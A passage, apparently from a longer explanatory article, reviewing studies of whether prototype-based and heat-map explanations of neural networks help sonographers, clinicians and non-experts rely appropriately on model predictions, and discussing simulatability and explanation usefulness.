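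An explanation could therefore reduce errors just by persuading people to defer to the network. To examine this, Nicolson and colleagues measured appropriate reliance, which means moving toward the network's estimate when it is more accurate than one's own first estimate, and not otherwise. Suppose a fetus is 180 days old and a sonographer first estimates 150. If the network estimates 175, moving toward 175 is appropriate. If it estimates 120, staying at 150 is appropriate. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, but the difference was not significant.

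Confidence rose by a small but statistically significant amount when the explanations appeared. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but they gave this opinion afterwards. Age, experience and earlier views on AI did not predict who would benefit, though with only ten people the study could have missed a link. One participant wrote that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Another lost interest in the network and stopped revealing its estimates. The participant whose error rose the most had found it interesting to see how the network reached its answer.

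Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations didn't match the way sonographers work. Sonographers usually take measurements such as head circumference and compare them with a growth chart. They aren't trained to judge gestational age by eye, and a similar-looking skull from another pregnancy gives them nothing to measure.

### Other studies with clinicians

The same pattern appears in other research. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of the better studies, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5%, which again was not a significant increase. Another study did report a significant improvement with explanations based on examples, from 78.8% to 80.9%.

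Two of the 51 studies used ProtoPNet. In one of them, explanations made clinicians more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and raised their confidence in both cases. Reporting only average accuracy could hide this harm if the model is usually right.

Of the 33 studies that measured trust or confidence, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model had misclassified, and two of those found a benefit. The evidence is also generally weak, with a median of ten clinicians per study and a high risk of bias in about 60% of studies.

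Asking clinicians which explanations they like doesn't show whether they can use them either. In a survey for *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), seven clinicians called similar-patient retrieval helpful, while 14 said its explanations could be improved, for example with closer matches. Written rationales got the most positive feedback, but a rationale can be easy to follow and still misdescribe what the model used.

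### Predictable answers with the wrong cause

An explanation that only stated the model's answer would have perfect simulatability, since people could always predict the answer from it, but it would not show why the model gave that answer. A list of similarity terms has nearly the same problem. The model's last step is to add up these terms, so anyone who sees enough of them can work out the answer without knowing why the encoder produced them.

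The networks that learned to use compression artifacts are a good example. A reader who sees the sheet for a compressed photograph can easily guess which species the network chose. The same reader would probably expect the network to choose that species for an uncompressed copy too, and would often be wrong.

To answer this question, participants must predict the effect of an intervention, which they did not have to do in *HIVE*, Davoodi and colleagues' study or the pilot. This task would be easy to add. Participants could read an explanation and then predict whether recoloring the bird's crown gray would lower the head's score. The experimenter would check their predictions by running the altered photograph through the network.

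Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Fel and colleagues in which participants first study a model's predictions and explanations, then predict its answers for new photographs without seeing any explanation. Participants who predict well must have learned something about how the model behaves, because they have no explanation to read the answer from. They could still be wrong about the cause, for instance if they watch for a head shape that always occurs with the color the model responds to.

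### Accurate explanations that people cannot use

A correct explanation can be too long to read, as with the guarantees that required hundreds of ProtoPNet's scores. Even a short one can be useless if the reader doesn't know what to compare. According to *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), prototype explanations often assume knowledge of the subject that non-experts lack, for example when a model identifies characters in an unfamiliar script. Someone who can't read the script can't tell whether two shapes are the same letter in different handwriting or two different letters. The paper also cites earlier research in which examples near the boundary between classes were often more informative than the closest matches, perhaps because they show which differences matter.

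Even an accurate explanation of the model's reasoning may not expose a mistake. Suppose a network confuses two species of sparrow because their heads look almost the same. An accurate explanation would show two nearly identical heads, which makes the wrong answer more convincing. A birder who knows that the species have different breast markings could catch the error, but someone who doesn't would probably accept it.
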